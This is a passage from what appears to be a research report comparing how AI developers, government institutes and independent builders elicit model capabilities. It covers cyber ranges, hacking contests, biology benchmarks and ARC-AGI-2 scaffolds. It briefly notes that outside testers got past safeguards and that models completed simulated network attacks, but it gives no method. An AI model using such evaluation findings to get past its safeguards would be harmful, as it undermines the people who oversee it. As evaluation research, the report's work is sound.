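The first two rows estimate how long an evaluator would have to wait for a better model at the small budget. The last row estimates how long ago a model with the large budget could match the newest models with the small budget. Recent progress has been faster than the older 4.7-month estimate, so 6 to 8 months is probably a better estimate of the wait than 13.

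The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. When UK AISI described its cyber tasks in May 2026, the longest would take a person 12 hours and only six would take eight hours or more. The institute wrote then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. It had kept the cap so that it could compare models over time, though it knew the cap understated their abilities.

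A smaller estimate from the later study doesn't have this problem. One recent model's time horizon rose sixfold over the same range of budgets, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the suite has tasks of both lengths.

### What developers already knew

Eighteen months before the March study, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model, with a graph of its accuracy rising as it spent more compute on each answer. On a difficult school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent.

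OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues, 2025) later compared this specialised system with OpenAI's general-purpose models.

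Anthropic discussed using more tokens in series and in parallel when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Its researchers were sampling several independent lines of reasoning and choosing one by majority vote or with a second model, as Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* recounts.

The general idea was public long before March 2026, but exams and programming contests are very different from cyberattacks that take an agent hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, covered a much closer case. OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, and in its cyber tests the model could work through up to ten context windows. OpenAI named the ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the model's much better cyber results. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had also seen the model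 complete internal tasks lasting more than 24 hours.

Outside evaluators made less use of compaction when they tested the same model. OpenAI writes that Irregular had the necessary scaffold but lacked time to experiment with it extensively. METR did not find that compaction performed significantly better than its usual scaffold, and Apollo Research saw a slight improvement, but not consistently across tasks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company keep ensuring third-party tests elicit enough from its models.

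So four months before the March study, OpenAI knew that longer runs improved cyber performance and had included them in its risk assessment. On 5 February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as having High cyber capability for the first time, a month before UK AISI and Irregular published.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's budget of ten context windows was large enough. An agent rereads its context before each step, and UK AISI counts those tokens every time. Ten context windows could therefore mean very different token totals, depending on how many steps the agent takes. OpenAI doesn't say whether scores were still rising at the tenth window. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so OpenAI may also have stopped too early.

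Much less is known about other developers. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources on how people had tested models on their benchmarks, including system cards, launch posts and leaderboards, and 42 of them gave no token limit. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* similarly criticizes system cards for usually reporting success rates with little or no analysis of cost.

An unreported token limit isn't necessarily low. But McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of 1 million tokens per task for Anthropic's published TerminalBench results with Claude Mythos Preview, a tenth of their own budget. TerminalBench tests general ability, so this doesn't show how many tokens Anthropic allowed in tests for dangerous uses.

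The evidence suggests that the evaluators were mostly correcting their own use of too few tokens. UK AISI had chosen its own low cap, Irregular had not had time to use compaction fully, and OpenAI was already running longer tests. No published case shows a developer underestimating a model in its risk assessment because its token budget was too small, though this could have happened at a company that doesn't disclose its budgets.

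The evaluators did contribute measurements that OpenAI's system card lacked, such as the share of tasks that models solve only after using 10 to 50 million tokens. A developer that already used long runs could learn from this that even longer ones were worth paying for. Acting on this would require a larger testing budget but no new technique.

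## The same model tested by its developer and by outside evaluators

Developers publish test results when they release a model, and outside evaluators sometimes publish their own for the same model. In each of the five published pairs described here, the two sides differed in the model version, the tasks, or the format they used, so a gap between their scores can't show which side had the better prompts or scaffold.

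An outsider can also learn something new about a model without eliciting more from it, by using a better test that shows a capability nobody had measured. Suppose a model translates 60 per cent of a set of contracts correctly. An outsider who raises this to 70 per cent with a new prompt has elicited more on the same test. But the outsider could instead test whether the model can spot contradictions between the contracts, and find that it usually can. The developer may be very surprised by this result, even though the model has not improved.

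### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024

UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, the predecessor of CAISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each ran its own tests with a simple ReAct scaffold. Staff first used development tasks to fix problems with the prompts and tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report tuning their agents particularly for the Sonnet models.

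US AISI and UK AISI both tested cybersecurity with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. With ten attempts, Sonnet solved 90 per cent of the 29 challenges that UK AISI rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, and 36 per cent of the 14 it rated at the level of a security apprentice.

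Anthropic also ran capture-the-flag challenges, but its *Model Card Addendum* contains no scores for them. The company writes only that the model had improved on certain types of challenge and did not need stricter safeguards. It describes its biology results in equally general terms, so in neither field are there scores from both Anthropic and the outside evaluators to compare.

US AISI did measure an elicitation effect in biology, using LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on the questions about DNA and protein sequences. With a Python interpreter and standard biology software, it did slightly better than the experts.

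Nothing suggests that this method was new to Anthropic, which already had the model write and run Python scripts in its own coding tests. Anthropic had also raised the model's success rate from 14.9 to 22 per cent in a test of operating a computer from screenshots, by improving the prompt and allowing 50 steps instead of 15.

### o1 in December 2024

The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 two months later, and this time the developer published cyber scores. The table compares US AISI's results with those in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024).

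| | OpenAI | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version of o1 | Near-final, with safety training | Early, without all the safety measures and with faults in tool use |
| Tasks | More than 100 capture-the-flag challenges at three levels | The 40 Cybench challenges, from professional-level competitions |
| Scaffold | Agent with standard hacking tools | ReAct agent with similar tools and repairs made for o1 |
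| Budget per task | 12 attempts, up to 60 rounds of tool use each | 10 attempts, up to 100 messages each |
| Solved at least once | 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level, 13% at professional level | 45% |

o1 scored more than three times as high on professional challenges in US AISI's test as in OpenAI's, but most of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. For its college and professional levels, OpenAI kept only challenges that needed at least two linked steps and couldn't be solved by copying a textbook example. Cybench covers a wider range of difficulty. Of the 18 challenges that o1 solved, 11 had taken the first human team to solve them 11 minutes or less. o1 solved none of the 16 that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. It would have scored 75 per cent on a test built from the easier part of Cybench and zero on one built from the harder part.

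The larger budget may have helped too, since o1 went on solving challenges at message counts where other models had mostly stopped.

Comparing o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version, is more informative because the result depends less on how hard the tasks were. OpenAI found that o1 did worse than o1-preview at all three levels, and largely blamed o1's poorer instruction-following. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found the opposite on Cybench, where o1 scored 45 per cent and o1-preview scored 35 per cent. The institutes had noticed that o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. If OpenAI's scaffold lacked similar changes, the institutes may have gotten better performance from o1 than OpenAI did.

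But this evidence is weak. The difference on Cybench comes from four challenges that o1 solved and o1-preview didn't, while o1-preview solved none that o1 didn't. Chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight. OpenAI and the outside evaluators also had different versions of o1. The blogger Zvi goes further in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that the tests in OpenAI's system card largely did not use the version of o1 that OpenAI released.

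UK AISI's results don't help show whether outside evaluators find gains that the developer lacks, because the joint report gives UK AISI's figure for o1 at apprentice level as 46 per cent in one part and 36 per cent in another. UK AISI also wrote that it had not had time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

METR also tested o1, and OpenAI summarises the results. With METR's baseline scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for example by adding a choice among six options at each step, and o1 overtook Sonnet's baseline result. The adapted scaffold was clearly better at eliciting o1's abilities, but the improvement was over METR's own first attempt, not over anything OpenAI had done. METR still thought that about 70 per cent of the failures were probably spurious. It had not known which tool formats OpenAI used in training,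 so it may only have been recovering performance that OpenAI could already get.

### The biology questions for o1

The most similar test that US AISI and OpenAI both gave o1 was ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench with 108 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. US AISI used the original multiple-choice questions, without tools. OpenAI rewrote the questions to require short written answers and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them for comparison. Both found that o1 did worse than experts. In OpenAI's version, the median expert scored 42 per cent.

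The scores can't be compared directly because the format changed, and a model can sometimes find the right choice by ruling out the others. US AISI tested this effect on 200 of the DNA and protein questions, and o1 generally scored lower when it had to write its own answer. Sometimes it was off by one, giving a length of 380 when the correct answer was 379. If US AISI had reported a higher ProtocolQA score than OpenAI, the format alone could have explained the difference.

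OpenAI also tested o1 on 350 virology questions written by SecureBio, and the model scored 59 per cent. OpenAI did the elicitation itself, so a comparison between developer and outside evaluator would require SecureBio to run the same questions on o1 with its own prompts and tools.

One set of results in OpenAI's card compares two scaffolds on the same biology-related computer tasks. OpenAI built one scaffold, and Ranger, a software-testing company, built the other, which included a web browser. On a task involving finding a record in a public database, o1 succeeded 83 per cent of the time with OpenAI's scaffold and 17 per cent with Ranger's. On a task involving placing an order on a website, the smaller o1-mini never succeeded with OpenAI's scaffold and always succeeded with Ranger's.

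An outsider's software can let a model complete a task that it can't complete with the developer's own scaffold, at least when the software adds a tool the task needs. But OpenAI ran both tests itself and had brought Ranger in for this purpose. The exact figures also deserve little weight, because OpenAI reports ten runs per task, which can't give a success rate of 17 or 83 per cent.

A small gain in biology could matter more now than it did in 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. If a model is that close to a threshold, a few extra points from a better scaffold might change the decision.

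### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

UK AISI has built two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent must attack from beginning to end. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack. In May, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint.

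| | Anthropic | UK AISI, April | UK AISI, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Mythos Preview | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
| Tasks | 35 Cybench challenges; 1,507 known software flaws to reproduce (CyberGym) | Two simulated networks | The same two networks |
| Budget | 10 attempts per Cybench challenge, one per CyberGym task | 10 attempts at the company network, up to 100 million tokens each | 10 attempts at each network, up to 100 million tokens each |
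| Result | 100% on Cybench; 83% on CyberGym | Company network: 3 of 10, with 22 steps completed on average. Industrial network: not completed | Company network: 6 of 10. Industrial network: 3 of 10 |

Anthropic turned off the model's extended thinking for its tests but gave it a tool for reasoning between steps. UK AISI's two posts don't describe the scaffold for the ranges. Any difference in setup hardly matters here, because the tasks have so little in common. Reproducing a known flaw in one program takes a single skill, while taking over a network requires finding several weaknesses and using them in the right order. A score of 100 per cent on Anthropic's challenges is therefore compatible with three successes out of ten on UK AISI's range.

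UK AISI credits the newer checkpoint, not better elicitation, for the rise from three successes to six. On the company network alone, the rise could also be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would produce results at least this far apart about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on the industrial network adds some evidence of a real improvement.

Other benchmarks also show a gap between the two versions. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It estimates that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only about three months ahead. Someone who compared a developer's score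 for the later version with an outsider's score for the early one could mistake roughly four months of progress for a difference in elicitation.

Anthropic's system card discusses network ranges, but the results come from unnamed outside partners who tested an early snapshot. The ranges it describes sound much like UK AISI's, although Anthropic gives the expert's time for the company network as over 10 hours. Anthropic may be summarising UK AISI's tests, so the card can't serve as a second measurement.

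UK AISI's range was a better test of Mythos Preview than Anthropic's capture-the-flag challenges. The model had already reached the top score on nearly all of those challenges, so they could no longer show how much more capable it was than earlier models. The range could still show this difference, and it gave the first published evidence that a model could carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network by itself. Anthropic also knew the model was skilled, since its own staff had used an agent to find unknown flaws in real software and turn many of them into working attacks. Developers build ranges too, and Epoch AI lists a suite of 15 inside OpenAI.

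### What a direct comparison would need

The published pairs include at most each team's results on its own tasks, and none from running one team's set-up on the other's tasks. If Anthropic ran its best scaffold on The Last Ones with the same checkpoint and 100 million tokens, its success rate could be compared directly with UK AISI's. Similar results would mean that UK AISI had contributed only a better test. If UK AISI did clearly better, it would probably have found something that Anthropic's scaffold lacked.

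Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks, is close to a common test. Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores different developers report on it are comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. But each model has only one score, so the results only allow comparisons between models. To compare elicitation, Irregular and a developer would have to run the same model separately and publish both results.

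Even then, a gap of a few points would prove little, because scores shift by that much within a single organisation:

- US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32.5 per cent on Cybench in November 2024 and 35 per cent in December.
- UK AISI's figure for Sonnet on apprentice-level challenges rose from 36 to 46 per cent over the same month. That corresponds to 5 of 14 challenges and then 6 of 13.
- Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 at 67 per cent on CyberGym in the Mythos Preview card. Epoch AI later changed its own figure to 74 per cent, following a note in the card for Opus 4.7.
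- Anthropic warns that some of its Cybench scores may differ from those it published earlier, because it found that it had marked correct answers as wrong.

### What government evaluators add

Private tests are the most obvious contribution of outside evaluators. Developers are unlikely to have trained on them, even by accident, so a high score is more convincing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 questions that require written answers. UK AISI also gave the questions to specialists with PhDs, who averaged only 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. These results make a model's score much easier to interpret. A developer could commission such a test, as OpenAI did when it rewrote ProtocolQA, but it may have less reason to keep making new ones for every field a government worries about.

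Studies with people can measure how much a model helps its users, which automated tests do not. UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols in virology, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the group with the model would have. UK AISI also had some AI-written protocols checked in a real laboratory. OpenAI's card for o1 describes a smaller study in which six biology experts used the model for a week and all found it useful. UK AISI's study measured the benefit to non-experts, which again makes it a better test.

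Governments can also call on specialists from their security agencies. US AISI had staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's runs and judge how realistic the challenges were. They may have drawn on classified knowledge, but reading a finished run can't raise its score. For its own tests, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare o1's answers with those of other experts, and paid for advice from companies that work on national security.

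Outside testers have also found safeguard weaknesses that developers had missed, including some in every system UK AISI has tested. But getting past a refusal isn't a performance gain, because the developer can already run the model without its safeguards.

UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in biology but published none of those results, although the two institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release. There is no published case in which a government evaluator elicited better performance than the developer did. This absence is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, because the institutes published far more on cybersecurity.

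## Independent builders who beat the developer's published score

Independent builders have beaten developers' published scores several times, sometimes by a wide margin. Most have only an ordinary customer's access to the models, but they greatly outnumber evaluators and can spend months on a single benchmark.

Many published scores come from simple setups that cost a dollar or two per task, so a builder who spends forty dollars per task may beat them with methods the developer knows well.

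### What builders have that evaluators lack

Suppose each team that works on a benchmark has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a useful new method. A single team will almost certainly miss it, but if 1,000 teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86 per cent.

Popular benchmarks attract many independent builders. ARC Prize (2025) counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in its 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3. The contest allowed no internet access, so teams couldn't use GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on a company's servers. The winners scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per task. Builders who use commercial models appear on a separate leaderboard, and only their results help show how well developers draw out their own models' abilities.

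Builders also have a stronger incentive than evaluators to pursue an unusually high score on one benchmark, because they can turn it into prize money or customers. Builders can publish freely, while evaluators often need a developer's approval. ARC Prize requires builders to publish reproducible code to receive its prize money.

A scaffold built for one benchmark can include choices that would be useless anywhere else. METR needs software that works on hundreds of varied tasks, but a builder who works only on grid puzzles can test nine ways of writing down a grid. Independent builders can also combine models from rival companies, which developers have little reason to do in their own products.

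### Hacking contests and a government bounty

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried to use this crowd for safety testing. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests that Palisade opened to AI agents in March 2025 on the training platform Hack The Box. The first had 20 challenges in cryptography and analysing compiled programs, with $7,500 in prizes. Seven agents took part, and four of them solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

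| Agent | Who entered it | Work on the agent | Solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | About 500 hours | 19 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Anthropic's standard product, with prompts for hacking contests | 19 |
| Imperturbable | One person | 17 hours, starting from Claude Code and another existing agent | 19 |
| FCT | A team from an AI developer | Not described | 19 |

Petrov and Volkov list FCT under "frontier labs" without naming the company. This is a rare case of a developer's team and outsiders attempting the same tasks, but FCT, CAI and Palisade's Claude Code all scored 19 out of 20, which is too close to the maximum to show which agent was better. FCT finished behind the other two only because the organisers ranked tied teams by speed.

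The contest did show that Palisade had set the difficulty too low. It had picked challenges so that its older agent would solve about half, but that agent solved 14. Palisade could have discovered this without a crowd, since its staff solved 19 with a commercial product and some prompts.

In the second contest, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to work with other machines, which Palisade's software was not built to do. This probably explains most of the gap. In *Cybersecurity AI*, CAI's makers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), call this style of contest "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They report that CAI ranked 22nd after the first three hours and finished 859th among 8,129 teams. CAI did beat most of the human teams, but their claim is too strong because it solved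 only about a third of the challenges.

Contests may also fail to attract the best builders. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although CAI's makers entered uninvited. Petrov and Volkov suspect that some of these companies have specific customers and don't need a public ranking.

They also collect older cases in which the first published score was far too low. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5 per cent on one kind of memory fault and 24 per cent on another. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, reached 100 and 76 per cent with fairly simple changes to the agent software. Google is a rival developer, so the case is better evidence of the first test's weakness than of what people without a developer's resources can do. Palisade's own staff raised GPT-4o's score on another hacking benchmark, created by academics, from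 40 to 92 per cent in five weeks.

In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute offered to buy or license agent scaffolds from the public that improved performance on planning and coding tasks. It also asked for new tests of dangerous capabilities, and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, at £100 to £200 per hour of development. After more people showed interest than it had expected, the institute extended the first deadline by two weeks and set March 2025 as the limit for finished work. The offer suggests that the institute thought outsiders might have better scaffolds than its own, but the level of interest doesn't show that anyone did.

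### External scaffolds on SWE-bench

A year later, in its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI published a longer record of how much other people's scaffolds improved performance. The report uses SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. One chart shows results over time for the strongest available model with a simple ReAct agent and for the strongest model with the best scaffold developed outside the institute.

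The better scaffolds stayed ahead throughout. Their lead was largest in late 2024, when they increased the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. If this increase is relative, as it seems to be, a plain agent that solved 50 of 100 faults would have solved nearly 70 with the better scaffold. Historically, a new model with a plain agent had not matched the best agent built on the previous generation of models, so a good scaffold improved performance at least as much as a new generation of training did.

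But a simple ReAct agent is a weak baseline, and UK AISI did not compare the external scaffolds with Anthropic's or OpenAI's best in-house agents. "Externally developed" also appears to mean developed outside the institute, so the upper line could include agents from model developers. The series shows that scaffolds mattered a great deal in software work, but it does not show that outsiders built better ones than developers did.

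The most recent results showed signs of convergence, and UK AISI couldn't tell why. It offers several explanations:

- Scaffolds may be losing their effect as models improve. A model that has learned to plan and check its work gains less from software that makes it do so.
- The benchmark may be running out of hard tasks. If a plain agent already solves most of them, even an excellent scaffold can add only a little.
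- Builders may need time to adapt their scaffolds to each new model, in which case the gap would open again once they had done so.

METR's finding that Claude Code did no better than ReAct with Opus 4.5 fits the first explanation best. METR's tasks were still hard enough for a better scaffold to make a difference, and Anthropic had plenty of time to adapt Claude Code to its own model. But METR's tasks differ from SWE-bench's, so the other explanations could still be right for UK AISI's series.

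### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

XBOW sells an automated agent that looks for security holes in its customers' software. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it assessed the model as comparable to its older o3 in hacking tests. Shortly afterward, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of XBOW's agent.

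XBOW's tests compared GPT-5 with other models inside XBOW's own platform, where the earlier set-up used a mixture of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. XBOW did not run OpenAI's scaffold on its tasks, so the doubling measures the difference between models. It doesn't show that XBOW elicited something OpenAI had missed, although the title suggests this. De Moor and Ziegler write that they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

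XBOW's result may still reveal a weakness in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a computer with standard hacking tools and saw hardly any progress over o3. XBOW gave it tools designed for language models, specialised agents and a coordinator to direct them, and saw a large improvement over every model it had tried before. With a plain scaffold, two models of different ability can get similar scores if neither gets far enough into the tasks for the difference to show.

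In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had already said that its hacking results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise performance substantially. The card also reports that Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator now called Irregular, found GPT-5 better than o3, which was evidence of progress that OpenAI's own tests didn't detect. Pattern Labs still expected GPT-5 to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

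XBOW ran its own tests and has a commercial interest in the result. XBOW (2026) wrote in April 2026 that it now belonged to a select group with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called a step change in finding vulnerabilities. If XBOW's platform again gets better performance from a model than OpenAI's own tests do, OpenAI may now learn of it before release.

### Poetiq and Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2

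The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard allows better comparisons because ARC Prize runs the official tests itself and reports the cost. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The official score comes from 120 tasks that ARC Prize does not publish.

By December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 per cent to 54 per cent, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's software has the model write a program to solve the puzzle, runs and checks that program, has the model fix any errors, and combines several independent attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, calls this kind of process a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of 2025.

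Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which also uses more computation on each answer, scored 45.1 per cent at $77.16 per task. It scored about nine points less than Poetiq's system and cost two and a half times as much. This is the best evidence in this field of an outsider getting more from a developer's model than the developer's published product did, because Google had also spent heavily to get a high score. With 120 tasks, nine points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so Poetiq's lead in accuracy could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for its lower cost.

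The method also worked on other companies' models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq applied it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Poetiq conceded to a critic that its ARC solver is specialised but said the wider system behind it is general.

### Twenty-nine answers and three judges

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a much higher score from a researcher working alone. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, explains how his system reached 72.9 per cent. He had developed the approach over several months on older models, with AI systems helping to design and program it. The final version solves a puzzle in four steps:

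1. It collects up to 29 independent answers. Eight come from models that read the grids as text, ten from models that see a picture of them, and eleven from models that write a program. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the answers, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one.
2. If the first answers strongly agree, it skips the remaining, more expensive ones.
3. It puts all the answers and the reasoning behind them into a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each picks the two most promising answers or composes a new one from parts of several.
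4. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one point. The two grids with the most points become the official guesses.

Judges are needed because a majority vote fails on the hardest puzzles, where most answers share the same mistake. On one puzzle, twelve answers gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. The judges noted that nearly all the answers had found the main rule and that the examples left open only what happens at the edge of the grid. They used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

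Land could measure the judges' contribution on the public tasks, which contain 167 grids to fill in. His system solved 128, while choosing the two most common answers would have solved 120, so the judges added eight. For one of those eight, they produced a correct grid that was not among the 29 answers. They also rejected a correct answer in 17 cases. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore seems to come from generating many varied answers, a familiar use of test-time compute.

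Detailed instructions, such as telling the model to identify the objects first and then the rule, made results worse on the hardest puzzles. Land thinks the model puts its effort into following the instructions, and that its answers then all go wrong in the same way. Slightly distorted pictures of the grids worked better than exact ones. Writing the grids as comma-separated numbers also helped, and a poor format could reduce performance by about 10 per cent.

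These findings may not hold generally. Land did not run a controlled test comparing independent answers with step-by-step refinement using equal computation, and Poetiq did well with refinement. His headline scores also come from one run each, because a full run on the public tasks cost about $2,400.

Land's table of official results shows that his system cost more than most of its rivals. His abstract mistakenly attributes the 54 per cent scored by Poetiq's entry to Gemini 3 Pro alone.

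| System | Builder | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | Google | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | OpenAI | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Refinement of Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 29 answers and three judges | Land | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the main model it used, at about 20 times the cost. Its lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is about three standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

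The true cost was probably lower, since the system cost $19.69 per task on the public tasks, where it scored 76.1 per cent. Land blames failed requests to OpenAI's overloaded service for much of the difference in cost. For the official test, ARC Prize also used a privacy mode that disables tools, so the models that wrote programs couldn't test them. The higher public score is only weak evidence that this lowered the official score, because Land had tuned his system on the public tasks.

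### How long the leads lasted

On 12 February 2026, nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, Google reported 84.6 per cent for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google could hardly have developed and tested that upgrade in nine days, so it probably had a better system than Land's before his result was announced.

The nine-day gap is between two announcements, but Land had submitted his system on 15 December 2025, 59 days before Google's report. He had assembled the final version within days of GPT-5.2's release, which shows how quickly a builder with a finished scaffold can take advantage of a new model. We can't tell from the dates alone whether Google or OpenAI had similar methods in-house during that time.

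Other builders were just as quick. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a 350-line agent that scored 85.28 per cent on the public tasks with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6. Imbue (2026), another AI company, reported 95 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $8.71 per task. Both companies measured their own scores, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with ARC Prize's official ones.

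| Date | System | Built by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 December 2025 | Refinement of Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 54.0% |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% |
| 3 February 2026 | 29 answers and three judges | Land | 72.9% |
| 10 February | Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Symbolica | 85.3%, own test |
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | Google | 84.6% |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 77.1% |
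| 27 February | Method applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Imbue | 95%, own test |

Outsiders and developers kept overtaking each other. Two builders, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, had led with their own agents earlier in 2025. Gemini 3, which Google released that November, scored far higher than both, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

New models tend to match or beat an outsider's score at a lower cost. *Gemini Takes the Lead* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost at $0.96 per task, and There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, dates the model's score to 19 February. That was sixteen days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, and anyone could now get a somewhat better score from a single model for about a fortieth of the price. Claude Opus 4.6 had already come within four points of Land's result on 5 February, at $3.47 per task.

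A scaffold often adds less to a stronger model. Symbolica's agent added 20 points to Opus 4.5's score but only 10 to that of GPT-5.2, which started higher. Imbue's framework, used with the same prompts for every model tested, multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5, a fairly weak open-weights model, by 2.8 and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. But Gemini 3 Flash gained more percentage points, 27 against 22, so the benefit doesn't simply shrink as models improve. Land expects the gap between systems like his and the best single model to narrow over time.

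Outsiders' leads may usually last longer than they did on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all report ARC-AGI scores when they release models, so they have a strong incentive to catch up. ARC Prize also suspects that the models have learned from public ARC data, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the best scaffolds stayed ahead of the next generation of models, at least when those models ran with a plain agent. An outsider's gain might last even longer on a task that no developer tracks.

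ARC Prize describes the refinement software it has seen as specific to one domain. It expects developers to build general versions into the services they sell eventually. Task-specific gains would then stay with outsiders who have specialist knowledge or a good way to check answers. When ARC-AGI-3 replaced the old puzzles with games in March 2026, an independent builder again reported a lead over the models alone. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims an unverified 36 per cent on the first day, against 0.3 per cent or less for the models.

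## How to tell whether the developer already knew

Beating a developer's published score, as independent builders did on ARC-AGI-2, doesn't show that the method was new to the developer. A company may publish plain results, keep some methods secret, or know that a scaffold would help but prefer to train its next model to work without one.

Readers often can't tell what produced a published score. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI gives SWE-bench scores for two of its other models, o3 and o4-mini. It ran them with an internal scaffold designed for editing files and debugging. An outsider who beats those scores can't check whether their own scaffold contains anything that OpenAI's lacks.

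### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
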